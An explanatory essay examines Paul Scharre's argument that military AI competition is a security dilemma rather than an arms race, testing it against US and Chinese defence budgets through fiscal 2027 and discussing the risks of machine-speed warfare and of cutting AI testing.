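# Paul Scharre's "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" and how to describe competition in AI

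## What did Scharre argue about the "AI arms race" in 2021?

"AI arms race" is a popular name for the competition between states, especially the United States and China, to develop artificial intelligence and put it to military use. In security studies, "arms race" refers more narrowly to an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rival states, each driven by the other. Scholars disagree about whether competition in AI fits that definition. The disagreement matters because a government that believes it is in a race may spend, test and negotiate differently.

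Paul Scharre made a detailed case against the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), a twelve-page policy essay in the journal Texas National Security Review. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. By 2021 he was director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The essay presents no new data. Scharre applies definitions from political science to military AI and concludes that there is no arms race. He spends most of the essay on two dangers he still thinks are real and on what governments could do about them. The first is that warfare could become too fast for humans to control, and the second is that militaries could field poorly tested systems.

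### Who was using the phrase

Scharre begins with examples of both opponents and advocates of military AI talking of an arms race. In July 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers published the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories wrote that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with these weapons. Their main reason was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would eventually have them too. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

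Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Washington conference in April 2018 that "there might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it," the defence news site C4ISRNET (2018) reported. Griffin said that America's adversaries understood what machine learning might do for them, and that it was time the United States did too. He also blamed a slow purchasing system, which dated from a time when nobody seriously contested the American lead in technology. In 2020, Will Roper, then the chief acquisition officer of the US Air Force, wrote of a "digital arms race with China" and urged the country to wake up fast.

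So the researchers spoke of a race in order to prevent one, and the two officials in order to get their own side moving.

### What an arms race looks like

Scharre's two classic cases are the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The term "arms race" may come from the first, a shipbuilding contest that began in 1898. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, British journalists coined it for that contest, possibly in 1921. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* describes a Prussian navy, founded in 1853, that lacked ships, officers and sailors for five decades, while Britain kept squadrons on five continents and a fleet larger than that of any combination of rivals. Germany then began building warships in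 earnest, and Britain built more in response. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear weapons in much the same way, until each had tens of thousands of warheads.

Scharre considers these arms races because they involve a spiral of spending. The rivals devote ever larger shares of national wealth to defence and often end up with little or no advantage over each other.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

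Scharre first argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, and not a weapon. People use such technologies across the whole economy, whereas a tank or a missile has one purpose. The comparison comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who called AI "the ultimate enabler" in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He gave the example of software that finds and labels objects in pictures, which does the same job whether it is tagging holiday photographs or, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven, going through video from drones.

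If AI resembles electricity, Scharre argues, nations may well be in a race, but it is a technology race to adopt AI across many industries. He expects the most important long-term gains to be civilian, such as higher productivity and better healthcare. Productivity matters most because its growth compounds, and a richer country can afford a stronger military.

His evidence is the industrial revolution, in figures that he takes from the historian Paul Kennedy. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their national product per person. Russia, which lagged, managed 7 percent over the same sixty years. The change between continents was larger still:

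| Share of world manufacturing output | 1790 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | about a quarter | 62% |
| China | about a third | 6% |
| India (with present-day Pakistan and Bangladesh) | about a quarter | under 2% |

By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land surface.

This is good evidence that being late to a general-purpose technology can be ruinous. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the size of an early lead depends on how fast others can copy it, and Horowitz thought AI could spread quickly or slowly. Early leads should shrink if private companies drive the technology, because it should then spread quickly, but they should last longer if the most important military uses come out of secret defence research. A country that loses a technology race may still lose as much as one that loses an arms race, since the European powers used their industrial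 lead to build empires.

This first step also has a gap, because states could be racing to arm themselves with AI even if AI, like steel, is not itself a weapon. As Military Strategy Magazine points out, the build-up before 1914 drew on the full infrastructure and techniques of the Industrial Revolution, and it included armies and the first air forces as well as fleets. The technology behind Kennedy's figures therefore also went into the battleships of Scharre's own main example. Horowitz made the same comparison to electricity in *The Algorithms of August* (2018), written for Foreign Policy a few months after his longer article, but he predicted "many AI arms races" among many countries and even some violent non-state groups.

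Scharre accepts that militaries around the world are working to adopt AI and that it can be used in weapons. He rejects the phrase "arms race" because military AI takes far too small a share of the defence budget to meet the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which depends on abnormal growth in military spending. AI's general-purpose nature complicates this argument because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or ballistic missiles, and Scharre admits that estimates of the spending are crude.

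### The security dilemma

Scharre proposes the term "security dilemma" instead of "arms race". In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe. He uses the account that the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis notes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended. British leaders tended to miss this. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The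 Germans, however, knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet.

Jervis sets out the logic with two simple games. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Everyone would rather have the stag, yet each will stay only if he trusts the rest to stay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the temptation is stronger, because each player's favourite outcome is to exploit the other. Put in terms of arms, a state ranks the four possible outcomes like this:

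| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1st | 2nd |
| It arms, the rival holds back | 2nd | 1st |
| Both arm | 3rd | 3rd |
| It holds back, the rival arms | 4th | 4th |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each side does better by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm even though both would prefer that neither did. If they expect to play repeatedly, cooperation becomes possible, much as in the Stag Hunt.

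Jervis argues that fear of the bottom row drives the dilemma hardest. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has to react to the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to live with a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and they may misjudge how vulnerable they are. AI probably makes this worse. Horowitz, who cited Jervis and wrote of security dilemmas over AI in 2018, observed that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to see than an aircraft carrier under construction, so governments will tend to assume the worst.

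A security dilemma can produce an arms race, as in Jervis's example of the Anglo-German fleets. Scharre argues that the same pressure exists in military AI without the runaway spending, and that it can still do harm. He gives the example of poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French work on chemical weapons. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

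The security dilemma is not an argument for restraint, however. Scharre takes this caution from Charles Glaser, another political scientist, who noticed that Jervis's definition does not explain why making a rival less secure is bad, since it might deter an attack. The trouble starts when the rival responds, and even then arming may not be a mistake. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) separated build-ups that a state's circumstances require from build-ups that fit them badly. In the first case, arming is the state's best policy, even if it leads to war. Only the second kind makes war unnecessarily likely. Scharre accepts this, and he wants the United States to keep competing in AI.

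Whether Scharre's term "security dilemma" fits depends on what the rival wants. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, ties the security dilemma to insecure states, which arm because they are afraid. The standard prescription for a greedy state, one that wants more than safety, is deterrence. In 2021, Scharre does not say which kind of state China is, only that there is no guarantee of good faith from Russia or China. Someone who thinks China is greedy could agree with everything he says about spending and still find "security dilemma" the wrong description.

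### The earlier critics

Much of Scharre's argument had appeared before 2021. Horowitz had already argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and, more briefly, had discussed the security dilemma. He had also argued against the comparison with the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes. He thought competition in AI would involve companies and countries all over the world, and would look more like the rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century. But he didn't object to calling it a race, and thought doing so could be useful if it got officials to act and the public to pay attention. Scharre, by contrast, advised governments to avoid claims of an arms race.

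In 2019 others put more stress on the harm that the phrase might do. Justin Sherman (2019), in *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*, complained that it made the contest sound winner-takes-all, as if the United States and China developed AI separately. He pointed out that Chinese companies had put billions of dollars into American AI firms, that researchers in the two countries wrote papers together, and that better cancer prediction would help patients in both. He feared that the phrase would encourage sweeping export controls that cut American universities and businesses off from money and knowledge. In the same article, he called for tougher action against Chinese theft of intellectual property. In a longer essay, which HSToday summarised, he added that AI is a catch-all name for a number of very different technologies.

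Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, came closest to Scharre's position, and he quotes her at the start of his argument. She wrote that competition in research and adoption across whole economies "is not really an arms race", and warned that describing it in military terms could lead to policies that intensify the rivalry and make actual conflict more likely. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) introduced her article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the same month, Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind.

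Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what goal countries in an AI race were supposed to be pursuing. Machine learning is a set of statistical methods with uses as different as recognising objects and composing symphonies, and they could not see what it would mean for a nation to win at it. They wanted the United States to keep its lead while talking to China and Russia about AI safety and the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. They also expected AI to bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future. That judgement was about the AI of 2019, and Scharre's argument does not depend on it.

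Sherman, Pascal and Hwang argued mostly from economics and diplomacy. Scharre drew on the academic literature on arms races for a definition that includes a growth rate, so later budgets can prove him wrong.

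## Does military spending still show that there is no arms race?

Scharre took his test from Michael Wallace. As Scharre reports it, Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, counted a build-up as an arms race only if it met four conditions:

- Two or more states increase their military spending at an abnormal rate at the same time.
- Pressure from the rivalry causes the increases, and domestic forces do not.
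- The states' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- The states have roughly comparable capabilities.

Wallace treated military spending growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as normal because that was the historical average. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 or 25 percent. By this definition, a state can modernise its forces with a particular rival in mind without being in an arms race. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about interdependence and comparable strength, so his case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* rests on spending.

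### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace wanted to know whether arms races make war more likely, so he needed a way to measure them. He fitted a curve to each major power's arms spending over time to get a smoothed growth rate. When two powers had a serious dispute, he multiplied their rates, so that the result would be high only if both had been arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

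Other scholars doubted that the link was so strong. Wallace's index was a product, so it could be high even when one state armed very fast and the other hardly at all. He had also split the two world wars into many separate disputes, which supplied most of the evidence for his link. Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) changed both the index and the way of counting disputes, and re-examined the major powers between 1816 and 1970. It found that only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that almost 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up before them.

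Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by applying the rival measures to the same sets of disputes. With Diehl's index, 14 of 53 disputes after an arms race led to war (26 percent), against 17 of 204 without one (8 percent). The difference is real but much smaller than the one Wallace found. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that nobody had yet shown whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, states armed because they already expected to fight.

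So an arms race in Wallace's sense is probably a warning sign of war, but a weaker one than he thought. If military AI doesn't meet his definition, that is only mildly reassuring, because by Diehl's count most wars between major powers began without an arms race.

### Scharre's figures

Scharre's evidence in 2021 was an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a research and news service. It found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of more than $700 billion. In October 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Bloomberg "came up with about 1%". He was recalling work from "a couple years ago", so this was probably not a new count. He added that the Defense Department itself did not have a good figure. He argued that senior officials might call AI their top priority, but the budget showed that their real priority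 was the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter.

These figures are shares of a budget, and Wallace's criterion is a growth rate. Suppose that AI starts at $5 billion in a budget of $700 billion and doubles every year, while all other spending stays the same:

| Year | AI spending ($bn) | Total budget ($bn) | AI share | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 700 | 0.7% | – |
| 1 | 10 | 705 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
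| 2 | 20 | 715 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 735 | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80 | 775 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 160 | 855 | 18.7% | 10.3% |

AI spending grows by 100 percent a year, yet growth in the whole budget does not pass Wallace's 10 percent until the fifth year. Wallace measured total arms spending, and Scharre was right on that measure, because something that took up 0.7 percent of the budget could not have made the whole budget grow abnormally. But people who speak of an AI arms race usually mean a race in AI. The natural measure of the Anglo-German naval race, one of Scharre's own classic cases, is spending on ships. The equivalent here is the growth of AI spending, which cannot be worked out from a single year's share of the budget.

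### The request for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for far more money than Scharre had been discussing. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives a total of $1,450 billion. According to Cushman's *Pentagon budget 2027*, written for the defence publisher Janes, acting comptroller Jules Hurst told reporters that this was a 42 percent increase. The individual services' increases ranged from 24 percent for the Army to 34 percent for the Air Force.

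Of the total, $102.5 billion was for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy":

| Item | $bn | Share of total request |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | 3.2% |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| AI "pace setting projects" | 0.5 | under 0.1% |
| Purchases of drones and other unmanned systems | 16.9 | 1.2% |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.4 | 1.0% |
| Logistics for drone forces | 13.5 | 0.9% |
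| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| Drone personnel, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **102.5** | **7.1%** |

Much of this money is not for AI. More than half of the $53.6 billion for drones was for logistics and counter-drone defences. The logistics money was for things like leased sites and container platforms, and the counter-drone money was for interceptors and fixed defences at more than 250 sites. Some of those defences may use AI, but AI is not the main thing the department would be paying for. Drones don't necessarily need AI either. Scharre pointed out on the podcast that the drones in Ukraine are mostly remotely controlled.

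The three items with AI in their names come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of the request. Adding the software for drones that work together brings the share to 3.7 percent. That is around five times the share in Scharre's 2021 article, though still a small part of the request.

The growth is much more striking. An increase from $5 billion in fiscal 2020 to $48.9 billion in fiscal 2027 would average about 38 percent a year. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Bloomberg counted research and development, while most of the 2027 money was for computing infrastructure. But 38 percent is so far above Wallace's threshold that only a very large difference in counting could account for the gap.

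The Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests drones with special operations forces, is an extreme example of the same pattern. It had $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to give it $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). This appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. But the department described its drone plan as a "multi-year investment", so it may not have meant to spend all of the money in 2027.

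The total request also easily passes the growth test, but AI is not the main reason. A 42 percent increase implies a 2026 budget of about $1,020 billion. Without the $102.5 billion, the request would still have been about 32 percent larger than the 2026 budget. If Congress had approved the full request, the result would have been a general military build-up that included a fast-growing AI programme.

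### What happened in Congress

Congress did not agree to the whole request. The Pentagon had asked for $1,100 billion in ordinary annual funding and $350 billion in one-time "mandatory" money, which included all of the $102.5 billion. The mandatory money needed a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority and so avoid a filibuster.

Leading Republicans doubted early on that such a bill would pass. Insinna (2026) reported in *'Not an option'* that Mitch McConnell, the senator in charge of defence appropriations, and Susan Collins, another top appropriator, both called it unlikely in June 2026. In November House Republicans told Axios that the package was "dead on arrival" without accompanying spending cuts. They had 16 days left in session before Democrats took control of the House, and many did not want to use them to add to the national debt,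 Santaliz (2026) wrote in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*. But John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes, CBS News reported. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation. He expected a final budget closer to $1 trillion, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*.

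Congress had still not settled the annual funding by then, although the fiscal year had begun on 1 October. House appropriators had released a bill of about $1 trillion in June (Insinna 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The Senate's draft followed in November, with a total of $1,072.7 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*).

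The senators moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into their annual bill, but most of it was for munitions, missile defence and the F-35. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That includes an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which is a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted but about 13 times the group's 2026 budget. The F-35 would get $14 billion. The Pentagon had requested more than three times that much for AI infrastructure alone, so Scharre's remark about the F-35 fits the senators' priorities better than the Pentagon's.

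Whether a budget of this size would count as abnormal growth depends on the accounting. The Senate's figure is about 5 percent above the $1,020 billion implied for 2026, before adjusting for inflation, and a final budget of $1 trillion would be a slight cut. Neither change is close to an arms race. But the 2026 figure probably includes one-time money from an earlier reconciliation law, and the Senate bill leaves out military construction and housing. The increase in annual appropriations alone is much larger. The committee called its recommendation the largest annual discretionary investment in national defence in American history, in real terms. It also noted that the sum was 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average. That does not look like the "ever-greater shares of national treasure" that Scharre associates with arms races.

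Wallace's smoothing would reduce the effect of any single year. He also measured spending, which can lag well behind what Congress approves. Almost a year after Congress passed the earlier reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. The growth condition therefore remains unmet, though a few more requests like the one for 2027 could change that if Congress funded them.

### Is the rivalry with China driving the increase?

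An arms race also requires a second state that is arming abnormally fast. The Chinese government announced a 7.2 percent rise in its defence budget for 2025, the same rate as in 2023 and 2024. Chinese inflation was close to zero, so the real increase was about the same. That is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race.

China's published budget leaves out some military spending, so the true total is higher, but this has a limited effect on the growth rate. If the hidden spending were half as large as the published budget, it would have to grow by nearly 16 percent a year to bring overall growth up to 10 percent. China publishes no figure for military AI, so nobody can properly compare the growth of AI spending on the two sides. Without that comparison, it is much harder to prove that there is a race in AI or to rule one out.

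Wallace's condition about causes is harder to check, because a government can have several reasons for the same budget. The Senate committee named China first among the threats behind its recommendation, but also named Russia, Iran and North Korea. It put particular weight on American military operations in 2026, including the war with Iran. Those operations had shown that munitions stocks were too small. The Pentagon likewise requested $4.8 billion for 373 interceptors for the THAAD missile defence system, partly to replace those that American forces had fired in the previous year.

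Other parts of the request had domestic aims. The largest part of the one-time money, $113 billion for the defence industrial base, was partly meant to support what the Pentagon called President Trump's "once-in-a-century revival of American industry". Another $36 billion was mostly for barracks and other facilities. Wallace's definition excludes growth that comes from domestic forces, although a larger industrial base would also help in a war with China.

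The AI money fits the condition better, because the Pentagon gave competitive reasons for spending it. It wanted the infrastructure to "build enduring strategic advantage" and the pace-setting projects to stay ahead of America's adversaries. But an arms race requires pressure in both directions, and these reasons do not establish that a particular Chinese programme caused the American one or that China will respond in kind.

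### Is spending the right measure?

Private companies pay for most AI development, and armed forces can buy the results. A military's AI budget may therefore be a poor measure of how much AI it can use. Scharre anticipated this objection in 2021. He replied that counting private spending would raise the figures but weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race, since most of that money does not go into weapons.

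Wallace's definition gives Scharre some further support. Companies build AI largely because they expect customers to pay for it, and that is a domestic force separate from the military rivalry. But the reply doesn't address the practical worry that a general-purpose technology can improve a great deal at private expense, and that a military could then become much more capable without abnormal growth in its own budget. Wallace's index would not detect this. Scharre gave his best answer later, on the podcast, where he estimated that the American military was at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the leading companies in adopting AI. If so, private progress turns into military power only slowly. The $46 billion request for AI infrastructure suggests that the Pentagon wanted to close that gap with its own money.

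Some scholars define arms races more loosely. Scharre acknowledges that thresholds vary and that some definitions have no clear number, but he says that a rapid increase in spending or in military forces is a common criterion. Allowing either is important for AI, because forces could change quickly even if spending did not. Horowitz, who predicted "many AI arms races" in 2018, did not tie the phrase to a growth rate in military budgets.

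An even looser account appears in an older essay printed by the Federation of American Scientists, or FAS (1987), in which the political scientist Samuel Huntington described an arms race as a situation where the military preparations of two states are "intimately and directly interrelated". On this view, the test is whether each side plans its AI programmes around the other's. American officials often say that the United States does. Showing that China does too would require evidence about Chinese planning, which can't be found in budget totals.

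Huntington also distinguished between quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, and qualitative races, in which they replace old weapons with new kinds. Competition in military AI would mostly be qualitative. Huntington thought qualitative races were less likely to end in war, partly because they do not demand ever larger sacrifices from the population. A test based on total spending could easily overlook a qualitative race for the same reason.

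## Which dangers of military AI competition does Scharre take to be real?

The two dangers that worry Scharre do not depend on how much a government spends. A military can hand decisions to software without a larger budget, and skipping a test even saves money. Both dangers could therefore be serious even though military AI does not meet Wallace's criterion for an arms race.

### The arms race in speed

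With AI as it was in 2021, Scharre thought that the best decisions would come from people and machines working together. But machines are much faster than people, and in a fight a quick decision can beat a good one. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors went to "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre takes this as the start of a spiral, which goes roughly like this:

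1. One state automates part of its forces so that they can react faster than people could.
2. Its rival fears that its own forces will now react too late. It automates too, even if it trusts its machines less than its officers.
3. The first state has lost its advantage, so it automates more.
4. Eventually the fighting is too fast for people to follow. They can no longer control how far it escalates or bring it to an end.

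Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma because each step makes sense for the state that takes it. In the end, neither side is faster than the other, and both have less control over their own forces.

Militaries already let machines act on their own in a few narrow areas. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. The crew of an American warship can set its defences to detect and shoot down incoming missiles without human input, because people would have too little time to deal with several at once. Militaries have seldom used these modes in war, and there have been accidents, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft. Scharre worries that this kind of automation will spread from the defence of a single ship to an entire front, where thousands of drones on each side respond to each other. Commanders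 could then change the general plan but not intervene in the fighting as it happens. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which this happens a "battlefield singularity", and some American writers call the result "hyperwar".

Scharre cares about human control partly because soldiers often have to follow vague orders. A government can tell an officer to defend himself but not to start a war, and the officer will more or less understand. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. He also gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov distrusted the system because it was new, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction; the satellites had picked up sunlight glinting off clouds.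 In a war at machine speed, nobody would have time for such doubts, and a government that had decided to hold back might find that its forces had already escalated.

High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in milliseconds, have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly plunge, as American share prices did on 6 May 2010. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading for a set time if a price moves too quickly. Scharre fears a military equivalent, a "flash war", which would be harder to prevent. A regulator can stop every trader at once, so no trader loses out to the others by stopping. States have no regulator above them, and a military that paused alone could lose the battle. They would have to agree on a circuit breaker themselves, and it would have to work while they were fighting each other. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit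 on warfare appealing but doesn't know how anyone could put it into practice.

Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed" even though his article denies that there is an AI arms race. He takes the phrase from biology, where Richard Dawkins and John Krebs used "arms race" in 1979 for a runaway escalation of adaptation and counter-adaptation. Better camouflage helps prey survive, which favours predators with sharper senses, which in turn favours prey with still better camouflage. Both species may change a great deal without either getting ahead. Scharre is describing this pattern, which does not involve budgets, and he admits that it does not meet the definition of an arms race used in security studies.

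In 2025 Scharre thought something approaching hyperwar might be 30 or 40 years away, although he said AI progress kept surprising him. He expected people to cede control much sooner in cyberspace, where an attack can take down a country's digital infrastructure in seconds. Physical limits would slow a flash war elsewhere, because missiles and aircraft take time to arrive. An exchange of missiles might last several hours, and even a lightning invasion would take days. That is much slower than a flash crash, but a few hours is still very little time for two governments to negotiate.

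Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there aren't really any examples of accidental wars, though there are many of wars caused by miscalculation. He doubted that a collision between drones in the South China Sea would start a full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. His more realistic worry was that automation would make a crisis harder to manage. If a drone did something strange, the other side might not know whether anyone had intended it, and leaders might feel they had to respond to look strong.

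### The race to the bottom on safety

Rivalry could also lead militaries to deploy AI sooner. A military that expects its rival to field a system first has a reason to shorten its tests. The rival then has more reason to shorten its own, and both end up with accident-prone systems. Scharre calls this a race to the bottom on safety, and he thinks the pressure would be greatest in wartime.

He expects AI to suffer more from this than older technology because it is harder to test. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported that deep neural networks were immature in reliability and maintainability, among other things, and that the usual methods of checking software might not work on them. In 2019 a RAND Corporation study ordered by Congress found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Those judgements apply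 to the technology and procedures of their time, but however good the models become, no peacetime test can show what a real enemy will do to confuse them.

Militaries are also used to accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Even in Iraq, accidents caused 19 percent of deaths. Commanders regard such losses as tragic but unavoidable, so they may accept an unreliable system if they think it is valuable enough. This tolerance isn't universal. The American submarine force keeps its accident rate very low through strict procedures.

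Scharre's main example of a shortcut is the testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The V-22 crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. One of its hazards was vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends too fast into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The programme had planned 103 tests of this hazard but did only 33, because of what government investigators called "schedule pressures". In April 2000 a V-22 entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had been more important than doing all the testing possible.

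The F-35 fighter suggests that the Pentagon's slowness does not protect it from this sort of haste. The programme took 25 years from first conception to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put the aircraft into production before its first test flight, rushing the stage where haste is most dangerous. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top acquisition official, called the decision "acquisition malpractice".

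These cases prove that an American weapons programme can skip important tests under pressure, even when the lives of its own troops are at stake. But the V-22's managers were worried about money and deadlines, and Scharre does not suggest that any other country was about to field a similar aircraft, so the cases do not prove that foreign rivalry has this effect. Two troubled programmes also do not show how common such shortcuts are. Scharre argues by analogy that if a funding deadline can lead managers to cut testing by two thirds, the fear of losing a war could probably do the same.

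Companies are a closer parallel to militaries because they have rivals. Scharre says the rush to beat competitors to market may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and with the automation in commercial airliners. But he presents this only as a possibility, and a military that is late might lose a war rather than sales.

Fear of a rival can also make militaries more careful, because an enemy will exploit a weapon that doesn't work. Scharre grants that militaries have strong reasons to field reliable systems, and that without competition they might manage AI more or less satisfactorily. But they may not know how much risk they are taking. Nobody at the V-22 programme, for example, decided that the aircraft was worth 30 lives. Accident rates for a new technology are unknown, and an organisation in a hurry can convince itself that they are low. Scharre compares this to the 1986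 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which sociologists have partly blamed on NASA's distorted sense of risk.

### What Scharre would do about it

Scharre first recommends steps a state can take alone. It should improve its test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that show whether a military system works as intended, and design its training, doctrine and equipment so that people keep effective control of combat. He considered better TEVV the most important step American defence leaders could take in the near term. The National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress, had concluded that AI would need "an entirely new type of TEVV". Scharre welcomed a May 2021 order from Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, for a new testing framework that would include monitoring of systems in use and feedback from their operators.

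This remedy suits the problem of testing much better than the problem of speed. A state that tests its weapons properly gets better weapons whatever its rivals do. Restraint in speed depends far more on what the other side does, because a state that insists on human decisions in a very fast battle may lose to one that doesn't.

Scharre also wants states to encourage their rivals to be careful. They could disclose something about how they test, and explain in public why unsafe systems are dangerous for everyone. But statements are easy to make, so he puts more weight on costly signals, which are actions that show intent credibly because they are expensive to fake. His examples are paying for AI safety research and for testing facilities. Such spending might not look like restraint to a rival, since well-tested weapons are also more effective. It would be more reassuring if it showed that American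 systems had to pass long tests before entering service, because China would then have less reason to rush its own. But officials such as Will Roper wanted to avoid the delay that such tests would cause. Scharre complains that senior defence leaders have sometimes treated safety and ethics as a burden that America's adversaries do not carry. He thinks reliable systems are an advantage in the long run.

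Scharre's last proposal is that states cooperate with rivals through joint declarations, codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures to lower the risk of accidents or misunderstanding. Academics from different countries were already holding unofficial talks in 2021, and Scharre hoped that governments would follow.

### American and Chinese testing since 2025

American policy has since moved away from his advice. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most tests, while the office oversees their plans and reports the results to Congress, so the cut weakened independent scrutiny but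 did not necessarily reduce the number of tests. Its effect on AI systems is hard to judge from outside. Hegseth said the cut would remove redundant work and did not justify it by a need to keep up with China. Still, if paying for testing is a costly signal that a state takes safety seriously, halving the test office sends the opposite signal.

In January 2026 Hegseth went further, telling the Pentagon in a strategy for military AI to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. This comes close to officially endorsing the trade-off that Scharre warned about. The trade-off could be right in some cases, because soldiers can also die for lack of a useful system. Scharre does not object to speed as such. He wrote that the key risk was whether a military takes shortcuts in safety to field AI sooner,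 not when it starts to adopt it. The Pentagon could follow both men's advice by saving time on contracts and paperwork without cutting tests. But the much smaller test office would make it harder for Congress to find out whether the Pentagon was doing this.

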